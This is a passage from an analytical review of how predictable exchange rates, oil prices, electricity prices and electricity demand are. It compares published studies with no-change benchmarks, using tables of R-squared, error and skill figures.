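Only the first term is predictable, and it shrinks to zero as b approaches 1. Dividing the variance of the predictable term by the variance of the shock gives φ²(1 − b)²/(1 − φ²), which determines the highest possible R-squared. With φ = 0.5, a forecaster can account for 25% of the variance of changes in x. For changes in the exchange rate, the figures are much lower:

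| Discount factor b | Highest R-squared for the change in the exchange rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 25% |
| 0.50 | 7.7% |
| 0.90 | 0.33% |
| 0.95 | 0.08% |
| 0.99 | 0.003% |

The result requires some shocks to the fundamentals to be permanent. The permanent part, which behaves like a random walk, then outweighs temporary movements in the discounted sum. Engel and colleagues conclude that beating a no-change forecast is a poor test of an exchange-rate model. They suggest testing whether exchange rates help to forecast the fundamentals, as they should if traders look ahead, and report evidence that exchange rates do help.

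Rogoff accepts that the result may explain why forecasts fail, but says it does not explain why the models failed in 1983, when they were given the actual later values of their inputs. Those inputs included interest rates, which already reflect what traders expect. He therefore attributes the poor fit to unstable coefficients, missing variables or some other fault in the models. *Exchange Rates and Fundamentals* questions the discount factor, arguing that in a full model of two economies, a value of one implies that exchange rates and fundamentals behave in ways that do not match the data.

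Engel and colleagues also object to using actual later values, because rewriting a model can change its apparent accuracy. For example, if the exchange rate equals x plus an error, it also equals two thirds of itself plus one third of the sum of x and the error. Treating the actual exchange rate as an input then makes the error only a third as large. Rogoff replies that this merely uses the exchange rate to explain itself, and that most studies avoid the mistake.

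### One hour to one day ahead

Machine-learning models have the same difficulty over much shorter periods. In *Forecasting Intraday USD/CAD Exchange Rate with News-Derived Monetary-Policy Signals*, Kodeih, Alnaggar and Cevik (2026) forecast the rate between the US and Canadian dollars 1, 3, 8 and 24 hours ahead. They used 17,517 hourly exchange rates from June 2024 to June 2026 and 927 news articles about the two countries' central banks. A language model, GPT-4o-mini, classified each article by whether it pointed to higher or lower interest rates. They made the forecasts from the news, past exchange rates, oil prices and interest rates, using models that combine many decision trees.

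The table compares the best of these models at each horizon with a no-change forecast. Errors are percentages of the exchange rate, assuming Kodeih and colleagues divided the RMSE by the average rate.

| Hours ahead | No change: R-squared | Best model: R-squared | No change: error | Square-root growth from 1 hour | Best model: error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9988 | 0.9150 | 0.065 | 0.065 | 0.549 |
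| 3 | 0.9967 | 0.9039 | 0.109 | 0.113 | 0.584 |
| 8 | 0.9916 | 0.8886 | 0.173 | 0.184 | 0.628 |
| 24 | 0.9764 | 0.8442 | 0.289 | 0.318 | 0.742 |

The error of the no-change forecast grew almost in proportion to the square root of the horizon. At 24 hours it was 9% smaller than square-root growth from the one-hour error would predict. Small random errors in the hourly quotes could explain the difference, because they add the same amount at every horizon and therefore make up the largest share of the error at one hour.

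The model's error at one hour was more than eight times that of the no-change forecast, a skill of about −70, despite an R-squared of 0.915. Almost all of this error came from failing to reproduce the current rate. The rate typically moved by only 0.065% in an hour, so a model that reproduced the current rate would have missed by about that much. Decision trees forecast by combining values from groups of similar hours in the training data, which makes it hard for them to match the current rate exactly or to forecast rates outside the range of that data. Forecasting the change and adding it to the current rate would avoid most of the problem.

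This also affects what the study can show about news. Kodeih and colleagues removed one input at a time and measured the change in R-squared. The most useful news input was whether an hour contained any central-bank news, and removing it lowered the R-squared by 0.012 on average. But the no-change forecast leaves only 0.009 of the variance unexplained, averaged over the four horizons, so no input can add 0.012 to a forecast that already uses the current rate properly. The news input must mainly have helped the models estimate the level, which they could have taken directly from the latest price.

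Forecasts of direction looked better. In 63% to 67% of cases, the models correctly predicted whether the rate would rise, while always choosing the more common outcome would have been right in 51% to 63%. Kodeih and colleagues take this as evidence that central-bank news is more useful for predicting direction than levels.

However, currency markets close at weekends, and Kodeih and colleagues filled the missing hours with the last available price and counted an unchanged rate as "not up". A model can therefore score well by detecting when the market is closed. For example, if the market closes for 48 hours each week, a simple rule could predict "not up" when the forecast starts and ends within the closure and "up" at all other times. This rule contains no information about which way the rate will move during trading. For one-hour forecasts, it is right in the 47 closed hours out of 168 (28.0%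 of the time) and whenever the rate rises (37.0% of the test hours), for a total accuracy of 64.9%.

Balanced accuracy averages the success rates for "up" and "not up" to correct for one outcome being more common. It doesn't correct for weekends, because the rule correctly predicts both every rise and the hours when the market is closed.

| Hours ahead | Reported accuracy | Accuracy of the weekend rule | Reported balanced accuracy | Balanced accuracy of the weekend rule |
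|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66.1% | 64.9% | 0.721 | 0.722 |
| 3 | 65.1% | 65.2% | 0.698 | 0.718 |
| 8 | 66.6% | 66.0% | 0.705 | 0.706 |
| 24 | 63.2% | 65.4% | 0.626 | 0.646 |

The models did about as well as the weekend rule, and they may have identified closures from a run of identical prices. The reported figures are therefore not evidence that the models could predict direction while the market was open, though they don't rule it out. A test restricted to those hours would show whether they could.

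### Why monthly averages look predictable

Many economic datasets give the average exchange rate over a month instead of the rate on one day. Holbrook Working showed in 1960 that averaging makes a random walk look predictable. A shock on the last day of March affects only one day in March's average but every day in April's, so part of the difference between the two averages is already known by the end of March.

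Suppose the daily rate is a random walk with shocks of variance σ², and each month has m trading days. The correlation between one change in the monthly average and the next is

(m² − 1) / (2 × (2m² + 1))

which is 0.25 for 21 trading days. A forecaster who has only the monthly averages can use this pattern to achieve a skill of nearly 0.07 against a no-change forecast based on the latest average. If shocks are normally distributed, simply predicting that the average will move in the same direction as last month is right 58% of the time.

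The rate on the last day of the month is much more useful. When it serves as the forecast of next month's average, the error consists only of next month's shocks. The first of these affects all 21 days, the second affects 20, and so on, which gives

MSE = σ² × (m + 1)(2m + 1) / (6m)

or 7.5σ² for 21 days. Repeating last month's average gives an MSE of 14.0σ², because that forecast also misses much of what happened during last month. Using the last daily rate therefore has a skill of 0.46 and predicts the direction correctly about 74% of the time, although nobody can predict the daily rate at all.

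| Months ahead | MSE from last month's average | MSE from the last daily rate | Skill of the last daily rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14.0σ² | 7.5σ² | 0.46 |
| 3 | 56.0σ² | 49.5σ² | 0.12 |
| 6 | 119.0σ² | 112.5σ² | 0.05 |
| 12 | 245.0σ² | 238.5σ² | 0.03 |

The gain is 6.5σ² at every horizon, so it soon becomes small compared with the total error as the horizon lengthens. For yearly averages, the last daily rate again has a skill of about 0.5 one period ahead, which is now one year.

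Tests of economic models on monthly average exchange rates can mislead researchers. A share index or interest rate recorded at the end of the month may seem to forecast next month's average exchange rate only because it reflects the same late news as the exchange rate itself. The last daily exchange rate is a better benchmark, because a model that cannot beat it adds nothing to what a user can learn from today's price. Meese and Rogoff avoided the problem for the mark, yen and pound by using rates from a single day in each month. Their trade-weighted rate was a monthly average, so they expected autoregressions to beat the no-change forecast for it in a large enough sample. Only one autoregression did, at 12 months, by 0.5 percentage points.

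### Purchasing power parity and longer horizons

The best reason to expect predictability over several years is purchasing power parity, the idea that a currency should buy about the same amount at home and abroad. If a basket of goods costs 120 dollars in the United States and 100 euros in Germany, the parity rate is 1.20 dollars per euro. At a market rate of 1.00, German goods are cheap for Americans, and demand for them should eventually raise either the euro or German prices relative to American ones.

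This happens slowly. According to Rogoff, half of a typical gap between the market rate and parity disappears in two to four years. To see what this implies for forecasts, suppose that the gap is an autoregression with a half-life of three years, that the exchange rate makes all the adjustment and that the forecaster knows the parity rate. If ρ is the share of a gap that remains after the forecast horizon and V is the variance of the gap, the predictable part of the change has a variance of (1 − ρ)²V. The whole change has a variance of 2(1 − ρ)V. Dividing one by the other gives

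skill against no change = (1 − ρ) / 2

The parity rate may also move at random, for example when one country's productivity grows faster. The last column of the table adds a random trend with monthly shocks of 2% to a gap with a standard deviation of 10%. Together they give typical monthly movements of 2.8%. The calculation assumes the forecaster can observe the trend and the gap separately.

| Horizon | Skill with a fixed parity rate | Skill with a randomly moving parity rate |
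|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 0.01 | 0.005 |
| 1 year | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| 3 years | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| 5 years | 0.34 | 0.12 |
| 10 years | 0.45 | 0.12 |
| 20 years | 0.50 | 0.08 |

Skill is close to zero at one month in both cases, even though the forecaster knows the gap exactly. It rises at first because more of the gap has time to close. With a random trend, skill later falls because the trend's shocks keep accumulating, while the gap can close only once. The forecast error grows throughout. At five years, the typical error with the random trend is 18.2%, compared with 19.4% for a no-change forecast, which would be a modest gain for a company planning a foreign factory.

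Nelson Mark's 1995 study reported the first formal evidence of such long-run predictability. He compared exchange rates with the values implied by money supplies and incomes, and found that the gap helped predict exchange-rate changes over several years. Engel and colleagues later forecast many currencies together, which makes the coefficient estimates more precise, and their models beat the no-change forecast at 16 quarters. They warned that the success might not last, since earlier models had also worked for a time and then failed. Rogoff adds that such models look much better against a random walk with drift than against a plain no-change forecast, which is harder to beat.

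Darvas and Schepp (2020), in *Forecasting Exchange Rates of Major Currencies with Long Maturity Rates*, use forward rates, at which traders can agree today to exchange currencies at a later date. The forward rate equals the current exchange rate, or spot rate, adjusted for the difference in interest until that date. If the ten-year forward rate is 1.20 dollars per euro and US ten-year interest rates are 1 percentage point higher than those in the euro area, the spot rate must be about 1.09. If the interest gap then closes while the forward rate stays near 1.20, the spot rate has to rise towards 1.20.

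Darvas and Schepp report significant gains in accuracy for almost all the exchange rates they tested. Their model works better when they assume the long-maturity forward rate is stationary. The data it uses are available immediately and never revised, which removes one common source of misleading test results. But it is hard to tell from a few decades of data whether exchange rates return to a stable average.

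### Five-year forecasts and 21 years of data

Engel and Wu (2023), in *Forecasting the U.S. Dollar in the 21st Century*, examined this problem using the dollar's rates against nine major currencies from January 1999 to March 2020. They forecast the change in each exchange rate from its current level. If rates return to an average, a high rate predicts a fall. The forecasts did extremely well by the usual statistical tests. For the simple average of the nine currencies, the in-sample R-squared for five-year changes was 0.76.

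They then simulated 5,000 random walks of the same length and ran the same regressions on each. The table shows how often a random walk produced an R-squared at least as high as the one from the actual data.

| Horizon | Slope | R-squared | Random walks with an equal or higher R-squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | −0.01 | 0.003 | 64% |
| 1 year | −0.22 | 0.11 | 49% |
| 3 years | −0.69 | 0.48 | 25% |
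| 5 years | −1.11 | 0.76 | 9% |

With shocks drawn from the actual monthly changes instead of a normal distribution, the R-squared at five years had a p-value of 0.06, close to the usual 0.05 threshold. The p-values for the slope and its t-statistic were much higher, at about 0.3 and 0.2.

These regressions have the same biases as long-horizon regressions for shares. A slope of −1.11 means that the best-fitting forecast was a return to the period's average and slightly beyond it, whatever the starting rate. But a forecaster in 1999 could not have known that average, because it depended on the next two decades. Even a random walk seems to return to an average calculated afterwards, since values above it must be balanced by values below it. The sample also contains only four five-year changes that don't overlap.

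An R-squared of 0.76 is also higher than one would expect from purchasing power parity. By the formula above, a steady return to a known parity rate can explain at most half the variance of exchange rate changes at any horizon. The excess suggests that the regression mainly fitted the dollar's swings in this period.

Engel and Wu also made out-of-sample forecasts, fitting each regression to the previous five years of data. They judged the forecasts with the Clark–West test, which allows for the extra error from estimating coefficients. A model can therefore pass the test with a higher MSE than the no-change forecast. For the currency average at five years, the test statistic was 2.96, which is significant at the 1% level according to standard tables. But about half of the simulated random walks produced a statistic at least as high.

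Economic variables did no better overall. Engel and Wu tried 13, including share-market volatility, the gap between long and short interest rates, and the real exchange rate, which adjusts for price levels and so measures distance from purchasing power parity. At three and five years, all 13 forecast less accurately out of sample than the level of the exchange rate alone. The strongest evidence after the simulations was for the real exchange rate at three years, with a p-value of 0.01. That result was no longer significant when they tested the currencies individually.

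Failing to reject a random walk does not show that exchange rates follow one. For the pound, the five-year R-squared was 0.44, and 56% of the simulated random walks equalled or exceeded it. The true R-squared would be only 0.34 for a currency that returned to a fixed parity rate with a half-life of three years. Random walks often produce larger values by chance, so 21 years of data are too few to detect such a return reliably. Engel and Wu lean towards the random walk partly because of economic theory and earlier evidence, and say that longer samples might show predictability. They did not try to reproduce other researchers' exact models, so their results cast doubt on Darvas and Schepp's forecasts without testing them directly.

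### Explaining the dollar and forecasting it

Two years later the same economists, Engel and Wu, reported in *Exchange Rate Models are Better than You Think* (2025) that exchange-rate models now work well. They regressed monthly changes in the US dollar from 1999 to August 2023 on interest rates, inflation, the US trade balance and measures of financial stress. The R-squared was 0.25 to 0.30 for the euro, the pound and three other currencies, and 0.40 for the Canadian and Australian dollars. A similar model fitted data from the 1970s to the 1990s poorly.

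Engel and Wu attribute the improved fit to more credible central banks. When traders trust a central bank to control inflation, unexpectedly high inflation leads them to expect higher interest rates, and the currency rises. Before the 1990s, many central banks had less credibility, so the same news could affect the currency in different ways. As evidence, Engel and Wu found that the fit improved as central banks became more credible, and that the dollar now rises immediately when US inflation is higher than forecasters expected.

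This does not contradict their earlier paper, because most of the inputs come from the same month as the change in the exchange rate. Of the eight inputs, only the real exchange rate comes entirely from the month before. The others include same-month changes in interest rates and in the extra return investors demand for risky bonds. The regression can show that the dollar rose in a month when investors became more afraid of risk, but a forecaster would have had to know beforehand that investors would become more afraid.

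Engel and Wu also tested the model out of sample, and in recent data it clearly beat the random walk. They followed Meese and Rogoff's method, fitting the coefficients to earlier data and then using the actual later values of the inputs. The models of the 1970s failed this test even with that advantage, so passing it is progress in understanding exchange rates. However, an R-squared of 0.25 to 0.40 would reduce the typical forecast error by only 13% to 23%, and only for someone who already knew next month's interest rates and bond prices.

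## Oil and electricity prices

Electricity use is much easier to forecast than exchange rates and share prices. This could be because energy is more predictable than finance, or because traders remove predictable price rises from anything they can buy now, hold cheaply and sell later. Comparing oil and electricity prices helps to show which explanation is right, because both are energy prices but only oil is cheap to store.

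### How storage limits expected price rises

Suppose a barrel of oil costs $70, everybody expects it to cost $90 in a year, and storing it for that year costs $8, including interest. If one-year futures also trade at $90, a trader can buy oil today, sell a futures contract and be certain of a $12 profit per barrel. Traders who do this push today's price up and the futures price down until the gap is $8.

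The rise that remains is of little use to a forecaster, like the interest gap between two currencies. It is a little under 1% a month. If the oil price typically moves by 9% in a month, forecasting that rise gives a skill of only about 0.01 relative to a no-change forecast.

Storage is less effective at removing expected price falls, because nobody can deliver next year's oil today. Owners of stored oil can sell it while the price is high, but only until stocks run low. Refiners also keep some oil even when they expect it to get cheaper, since running out would stop their plants. Economists call the benefit of having oil on hand the convenience yield. During a shortage, the current price can therefore stay well above the price people expect a year later.

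### Forecasts of the oil price

Many central banks and the International Monetary Fund use futures prices as their oil price forecasts. *Forecasting the Price of Oil* (Alquist, Kilian and Vigfusson, 2011) tests this practice on West Texas Intermediate, the main US crude oil, from 1991 to 2009. The last three columns of the table give each method's MSE divided by that of the no-change forecast, so a figure below 1 means the method did better.

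| Months ahead | No change: RMSE | Square-root growth from 1 month | Futures price | Recent trend continues | Recent change in raw-material prices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $4.51 | $4.51 | 0.99 | 1.40 | 0.91 |
| 3 | $9.77 | $7.81 | 1.00 | 1.68 | 0.78 |
| 6 | $14.91 | $11.04 | 0.99 | 2.23 | 1.06 |
| 9 | $16.80 | $13.52 | 0.98 | 2.82 | 1.08 |
| 12 | $17.39 | $15.62 | 0.94 | 3.75 | 1.04 |

The no-change forecast's error grew faster than the square root of the horizon up to six months and more slowly after that. Because the errors are in dollars, the rise and collapse of the oil price in 2008 probably account for much of this pattern.

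Oil futures prices were only slightly more accurate than a no-change forecast up to nine months ahead. Their 6% advantage at 12 months depends on data from 2008. In a larger set of daily futures prices, the 12-month advantage was 7%, but it disappeared when Alquist and colleagues left out the data after March 2008. At horizons of two to seven years, the mean squared error of futures prices was 16% to 28% higher than that of the no-change forecast, although the seven-year figure is based on only 22 forecasts.

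When Alquist and colleagues extended the latest month's growth rate for a year, the MSE was 180 times that of a no-change forecast. Recent changes in the prices of other industrial raw materials improved forecasts up to three months ahead, probably because a strong world economy raises demand for both oil and those materials. Over five years, adding expected inflation to the current price lowered the MSE by 15%.

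The best models of the real (inflation-adjusted) oil price also had some skill. One combined past prices with oil production, oil stocks and an index of world economic activity. For the average price US refiners paid for imported oil, its MSE was 19% below that of the no-change forecast at one month and 6% below at six months, but 5% above at nine months. Part of the one-month gain may come from monthly averaging, which also makes exchange rates look predictable. *Forecasting the Real Price of Oil in a Changing World* got better results by combining the forecasts of several models. Over about 20 years, the combinations beat the no-change forecast at every horizon up to two years, with an MSE up to 18% lower, which reduces the typical error by at most 9%.

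Ellwanger and Snudden later reached a more favourable view of futures in *Futures prices are useful predictors of the spot price of crude oil*. Their forecasts of the next month's average oil price, based on end-of-month futures prices, had an MSE 40% below that of repeating the latest monthly average. But if oil followed a random walk, forecasting with its last daily price would reduce the MSE by about 46%, by the same calculation as for exchange rates. The one-month result is therefore weak evidence that futures contain information beyond the latest price.

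Ellwanger and Snudden's results for one to five years ahead are harder to dismiss, because averaging has little effect at those horizons. Futures prices were significantly more accurate than a no-change forecast whenever the test period extended beyond 2014. They point out that trading in long-dated futures had grown by then. However, the oil price roughly halved in late 2014, after a period when long-dated futures had been cheaper than oil for immediate delivery, so that single fall may explain part of the improvement.

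### Official oil forecasts

The US Energy Information Administration (EIA) publishes monthly forecasts for up to two years ahead. *A look back at our forecast for global crude oil prices* (2025) reports that in January 2024 the EIA forecast an average price of 82 dollars that year for Brent, the main international oil price. The actual average was 81 dollars. But the price had also averaged 82 dollars in 2023, so a forecast of no change would have been equally accurate.

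The forecasts for 2026 were far too low. In January the EIA expected Brent to average 55.87 dollars a barrel for the year, according to Rigzone's *EIA Sees Brent Price Dropping in 2026, 2027* (2026). Brent had averaged 63 dollars in December (Oil & Gas Journal, 2026), and the EIA expected growing stocks to push the price down. Instead, attacks on tankers and the closure of the Strait of Hormuz cut exports from the Middle East.

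| Period in 2026 | EIA's January forecast | No change from December | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| July to September | $55 | $63 | $96 |
| October | $53 (for the quarter) | $63 | $124 |
| Whole year | $56 | $63 | $97 (November estimate) |

The July to September outcome comes from monthly averages in the September and October editions of the EIA's *Short-Term Energy Outlook* (2026). The October price and the estimate for the year come from the November edition, as reported in Anadolu Ajansı's *EIA, petrol fiyatı tahminlerini üst üste dördüncü ayda da yükseltti*. The no-change forecast was closer in all three rows, but it was still off by 34 dollars for the year. A forecaster could not have foreseen the disruption from storage costs and futures prices.

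In its October edition, the EIA forecast that Brent would fall from 114 dollars in September to an average of 84 in 2027, as Middle Eastern exports recover. Storage cannot remove an expected fall like this while stocks are short.

*Quantifying Uncertainty in Energy Forecasting* (Agovic, 2026) compared the EIA's forecasts from 2004 to 2024 with the outcomes. Forecasts of physical quantities, such as US oil production, were fairly accurate, while those of fuel and electricity prices had much larger errors. Agovic also found that error ranges based on a normal distribution understate the chance of extreme price spikes.

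### Why electricity prices have a daily cycle

Grid operators have to match supply and demand at every moment. In most European markets, companies bid each day for every hour of the next, and the most expensive offer needed to meet demand sets the price for everyone. At midday, solar power may cover much of the demand at almost no running cost. After sunset, gas plants often set the price. This pattern is easy to foresee, but profiting from it requires storing electricity at midday and selling it in the evening.

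Suppose that electricity costs 20 dollars per megawatt-hour (MWh) at midday. A battery returns 85% of the electricity put into it, and each MWh of charging adds 30 dollars in wear and other costs. The battery's owner breaks even when

0.85 × evening price = 20 + 30

or at an evening price of about 59 dollars. Electricity can therefore cost nearly three times as much in the evening as at midday, every day, without anyone being able to profit from the difference. Storing a barrel of oil for the same few hours costs a few cents at most.

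Samuelson's argument still applies to a futures contract for electricity next Friday evening. A trader can buy that contract today and sell it tomorrow without storing any electricity, so changes in its price should be hard to forecast. The forecastable part of electricity prices is how they differ between hours.

### Day-ahead forecasts, spikes and negative prices

*Forecasting day-ahead electricity prices* (2020) set up an open benchmark with two standard forecasting methods and data from five markets. One method is a neural network, and the other is LEAR, a linear regression that removes inputs of little use by setting their coefficients to zero. The version of LEAR described in *Regime-Aware Conditional Neural Processes with Multi-Criteria Decision Support* (2025) uses past prices and forecasts of demand and renewable output, with 247 coefficients for each hour of the day.

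The test in *Electricity Price Forecasting* (2022) covers two years in each market, all between 2015 and 2018, and its simple benchmark is the price at the same hour one week earlier. The table shows results for averages of several versions of each method. MAE and RMSE are in euros per MWh, or dollars for PJM, a large market in the eastern United States.

| Market | LEAR: MAE relative to last week's price | Neural network: MAE relative to last week's price | Neural network: MAE | Neural network: RMSE | Neural network: MAPE |
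|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nordic and Baltic | 0.42 | 0.40 | 1.67 | 3.33 | 5% |
| PJM | 0.48 | 0.44 | 2.78 | 4.64 | 29% |
| Belgium | 0.60 | 0.57 | 5.82 | 16.13 | 26% |
| France | 0.54 | 0.53 | 3.91 | 11.74 | 15% |
| Germany | 0.40 | 0.38 | 3.44 | 6.00 | 96% |

The neural network's average error was 43% to 62% smaller than the error from repeating last week's price, so day-ahead electricity prices are far more predictable than next-day share prices. The network was only slightly more accurate than the linear regression and needed up to 100 times as much computing. Five years later, *Regime-Aware Conditional Neural Processes with Multi-Criteria Decision Support* still used both methods as benchmarks for a new model.

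Price spikes strongly affect the RMSE. For normally distributed errors, the RMSE is 1.25 times the MAE, but in France it was three times the MAE. A few large misses can produce such a ratio. If a forecast is wrong by 3 euros in 99 hours and by 100 euros in one, the MAE is about 4 euros and the RMSE more than 10. In France and Belgium, the neural network had a lower MAE than LEAR but a higher RMSE, so the better method depends on how much large misses matter to the user.

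Prices near zero inflate percentage errors. If the forecast is 3.10 euros and the price turns out to be 0.10, the error is 3 euros, or 3,000% of the price. This is probably why the German MAPE was 96% although the typical error was small. Prices can be negative when wind and solar output is high, because some producers would rather pay to keep running than shut down.

### From one day to one year ahead

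In *From day-ahead to mid and long-term horizons*, Ghelasi and Ziel (2024) tested 11 models of German hourly electricity prices at horizons from one day to 360 days. They compared the models with the average price for each weekday and with a forecast that repeats the latest suitable price (for a Saturday, for example, last Saturday's). The tests ran from April 2018 to April 2024. The table shows the lowest error any model achieved at each horizon, in euros per MWh, and the corresponding skill based on MSE.

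| Days ahead | Best model: RMSE | Latest price: RMSE | Weekday average: RMSE | Skill against latest price | Skill against weekday average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24.2 | 39.5 | 77.0 | 0.62 | 0.90 |
| 7 | 41.1 | 47.2 | 76.9 | 0.24 | 0.71 |
| 14 | 47.0 | 53.1 | 77.2 | 0.22 | 0.63 |
| 30 | 54.4 | 61.8 | 77.8 | 0.23 | 0.51 |
| 90 | 66.3 | 72.6 | 78.8 | 0.17 | 0.29 |
| 180 | 75.9 | 87.3 | 79.7 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
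| 360 | 78.9 | 98.4 | 80.2 | 0.36 | 0.03 |

The error in electricity price forecasts rises by 70% in the first week. Forecasters can predict tomorrow's wind, sunshine and demand well, but are much less accurate a week ahead. After that, most of the remaining skill comes from knowing the price level, which depends on the cost of gas, coal and carbon permits. Traders can store the fuels and hold the permits, so fuel and permit prices behave much like a random walk. Electricity prices therefore combine a daily cycle that forecasters know well in advance with a level that is about as hard to forecast as the price of oil.

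The errors are unusually large because the tests include the energy crisis. German prices averaged about 40 euros before late 2021 and rose above 800 in 2022. Choosing the best model after the tests makes the results look slightly better than a forecaster could have expected.

Including fuel prices can make long-range electricity price forecasts worse. At 360 days, a standard model that included them had an RMSE of 188 euros, compared with 80 for the weekday average. To find out why, Ghelasi and Ziel added computer-generated random walks to the inputs. At long horizons the model often gave these meaningless series substantial weight, because two series that both drift for years can appear related by chance. They got better results by estimating how fuel prices affect electricity prices on the same day, then plugging in fuel futures prices for the target date. This cut the error at 360 days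 to 97 euros, which was still higher than the weekday average's.

### Batteries and the daily price gap

If the daily price cycle exists because storage is expensive, it should shrink as storage gets cheaper. Batteries raise midday prices by buying electricity and lower evening prices by selling it. Lithium-ion battery prices have fallen by more than 90% over the past decade, according to the California Energy Commission (2026). Battery capacity on California's main grid grew from about 500 megawatts in 2020 to 13,000 megawatts in December 2024 (*2024 Special Report on Battery Storage*, published in 2025 by the grid's operator, CAISO).

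California's price gap has narrowed in most of the recent months with data. The research company Modo Energy (2026) found that between March 2025 and March 2026, average evening prices fell from 46.43 to 33.32 dollars per MWh, while midday prices rose from −5.32 to 0.95. The average gap between each day's four most expensive and four cheapest hours fell by 38%, from 58 to 36 dollars per MWh. Modo Energy also found that the gap in April was 35% smaller than a year earlier.

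Gas prices, wind and solar output also affected prices. Modo Energy's *CAISO batteries earned $1.9/kW in February 2026* attributes that month's lower evening prices to cheap gas and its higher midday prices to a 42% larger battery fleet. In April, stronger wind lowered evening prices and weaker solar output raised midday ones. Aurora Energy Research estimated, as pv magazine reported, that the price in one five-minute period on 20 March 2026 would have been about −50 dollars without battery charging, instead of −8.34. But prices that day were unusual, so the effect of batteries is probably smaller at most other times.

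The gap widened again in August 2026, when average demand was 8% higher than a year earlier. Modo Energy reports that the day-ahead gap grew by 34% and the real-time gap by 56%. On 26 August, real-time prices in southern California stayed above 1,000 dollars for several hours. Batteries cannot hold the price down further once they are empty or discharging at full power.

The change in eastern and southern Australia is larger. Grid battery capacity there more than doubled in a year to over 9,000 MW, according to *How Australia's energy markets are evolving*, by the market operator AEMO. NewsBase reports that batteries set the price nearly 40% of the time during evening peaks in late 2025, up from less than 5% a year earlier. By the second quarter of 2026, the gap between the prices at which batteries could buy and sell power had fallen by 85% in a year, according to Energy-Storage.news' *NEM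 battery price spreads fall 85% in a year*.

Part of this fall reflects cheaper electricity in general. AEMO's *QED Q2 2026 MEI Briefing* reports a 47% drop in average prices and also mentions mild weather. The gap still shrank by about 72% relative to the average price. Home batteries also contributed, as households with both solar panels and a battery took 73% less electricity from the grid in the evening than those with solar panels alone.

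A smaller daily cycle would make electricity prices look less predictable, even if forecasts were no less accurate in dollars. Suppose the cycle has a standard deviation of 20 dollars and all other price movements together have a standard deviation of 15 dollars. A forecaster who knows only the cycle has an RMSE of 15 dollars and a correlation of 0.80 with the outcome. If the cycle shrinks by 38%, as the gap did in California in March, the RMSE is still 15 dollars but the correlation falls to 0.64. If batteries also reduced price spikes, the RMSE would fall too. But most grid batteries store only a few hours of electricity, so they can do little about price differences between seasons.

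## Electricity demand, wind and solar output from one hour to one month ahead

Over a few weeks, the hour, the date and the weather explain most of the changes in electricity demand, and of these only the weather is uncertain. Fuel costs affect demand much less than they affect electricity prices over this period, because most households and offices use about as much power when gas is expensive as when it is cheap.

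### The parts of electricity demand

A region's demand is roughly the sum of a calendar part, a response to temperature and a remainder. The calendar part is the typical demand for that hour, weekday and time of year, adjusted for public holidays. The temperature response is the change in demand when the weather is warmer or colder than normal for the date. The remainder includes the effects of events such as a factory shutdown or a televised football final.

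The calendar part of electricity demand stays predictable for months because daily habits change slowly, although growth in demand matters over several years. The temperature response is predictable for about as long as temperature itself, which can be forecast well for a few days and hardly at all after two weeks. Any remaining deviation fades within hours or days. If demand at noon is 2% higher than the date and temperature would suggest, it will probably still be higher than expected at one o'clock, but this helps little in forecasting tomorrow's demand.

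How much a temperature error affects a demand forecast depends on the temperature. People use more electricity for heating when it is cold and for cooling when it is hot, with a comfortable range in between. Neupane (2026), in *Forecasting Daily Household Electricity Demand in a Hot-Arid City*, counts heating needs below 18 °C and cooling needs above 24 °C. By that rule, a temperature forecast that is 2 °C too low leads to an underestimate of demand on a 30 °C day but has no effect on a 21 °C day.

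In this example, the calendar part of demand has a standard deviation of 15% of average demand, and the forecaster's estimate of it is typically off by 0.5%. Temperature departs from the seasonal normal with a standard deviation of 4 °C, and each degree changes demand by 1%. The remainder has a standard deviation of 2% and follows an autoregression that keeps 90% of its value from one hour to the next. If the three errors are uncorrelated, the mean squared error of the demand forecast is the sum of their mean squares. The table uses assumed temperature errors that grow with the horizon roughly as those of real forecasts do.

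| Horizon | Temperature forecast error | Error from the remainder | Total demand error | Correlation with demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 0.3 °C | 0.9% | 1.0% | 0.998 |
| 6 hours | 0.6 °C | 1.7% | 1.9% | 0.993 |
| 1 day | 1.2 °C | 2.0% | 2.4% | 0.988 |
| 3 days | 1.8 °C | 2.0% | 2.7% | 0.985 |
| 7 days | 3.0 °C | 2.0% | 3.6% | 0.973 |
| 14 days | 3.9 °C | 2.0% | 4.4% | 0.960 |
| 30 days | 4.0 °C | 2.0% | 4.5% | 0.958 |

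The error levels off at 4.5%, less than a third of demand's standard deviation of 15.7%, because the forecaster still knows the calendar part a month ahead. Most of the error comes from the remainder during the first day and from the weather at horizons of a week or more. The weather accounts for about 80% of the MSE at 30 days. Repeating the demand from the same hour a week earlier would give an error of about 6.3%, because that forecast also carries over last week's unusual weather.

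Grid operators can directly measure how much of the error in a demand forecast comes from the weather forecast. ERCOT, which runs most of the Texas grid, forecasts demand for each of the next 168 hours and publishes its average percentage error for each month at three hours, six hours and one day ahead. It also publishes a "backcast", which reruns the same models with the weather that actually occurred. The backcast's error comes from the models or from the remainder. In the example above, a backcast would have an error of 2.1%, and the weather forecast would account for the rise from there to 4.5%.

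### Forecasts for the Texas grid

In *Empirical Assessment of Time-Series Foundation Models For Power System Forecasting Applications*, Za'ter and Hodge (2026) compared ten neural networks on five-minute data from Texas for 2017 and 2018. The demand data are measurements, while the wind and solar data are estimates of what each plant would have produced, calculated from weather data and the plant's location and equipment. They trained the networks on data from 2017 and tested them on six months of 2018.

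Five of the ten are foundation models, which their developers have already trained on large collections of series from many fields. One of them, TimesFM, was trained on 100 billion values but still did poorly when Za'ter and Hodge applied it to Texas without further training, with day-ahead errors of 7.8% for demand, 8.7% for wind and 9.3% for solar. They then fine-tuned it by continuing its training on the Texas data, which gave it the lowest mean absolute error of all ten at every horizon. The table compares the fine-tuned model with an LSTM, an older type of network trained only on the Texas data. Errors are percentages of the series' peak, averaged over individual plants or demand zones.

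| Series | TimesFM: 1 hour | TimesFM: 6 hours | TimesFM: 24 hours | LSTM: 1 hour | LSTM: 6 hours | LSTM: 24 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demand | 1.0% | 1.2% | 2.8% | 1.5% | 1.7% | 3.8% |
| Wind | 1.8% | 2.4% | 3.8% | 2.8% | 3.6% | 6.9% |
| Solar | 2.1% | 2.6% | 3.7% | 3.1% | 3.8% | 6.7% |

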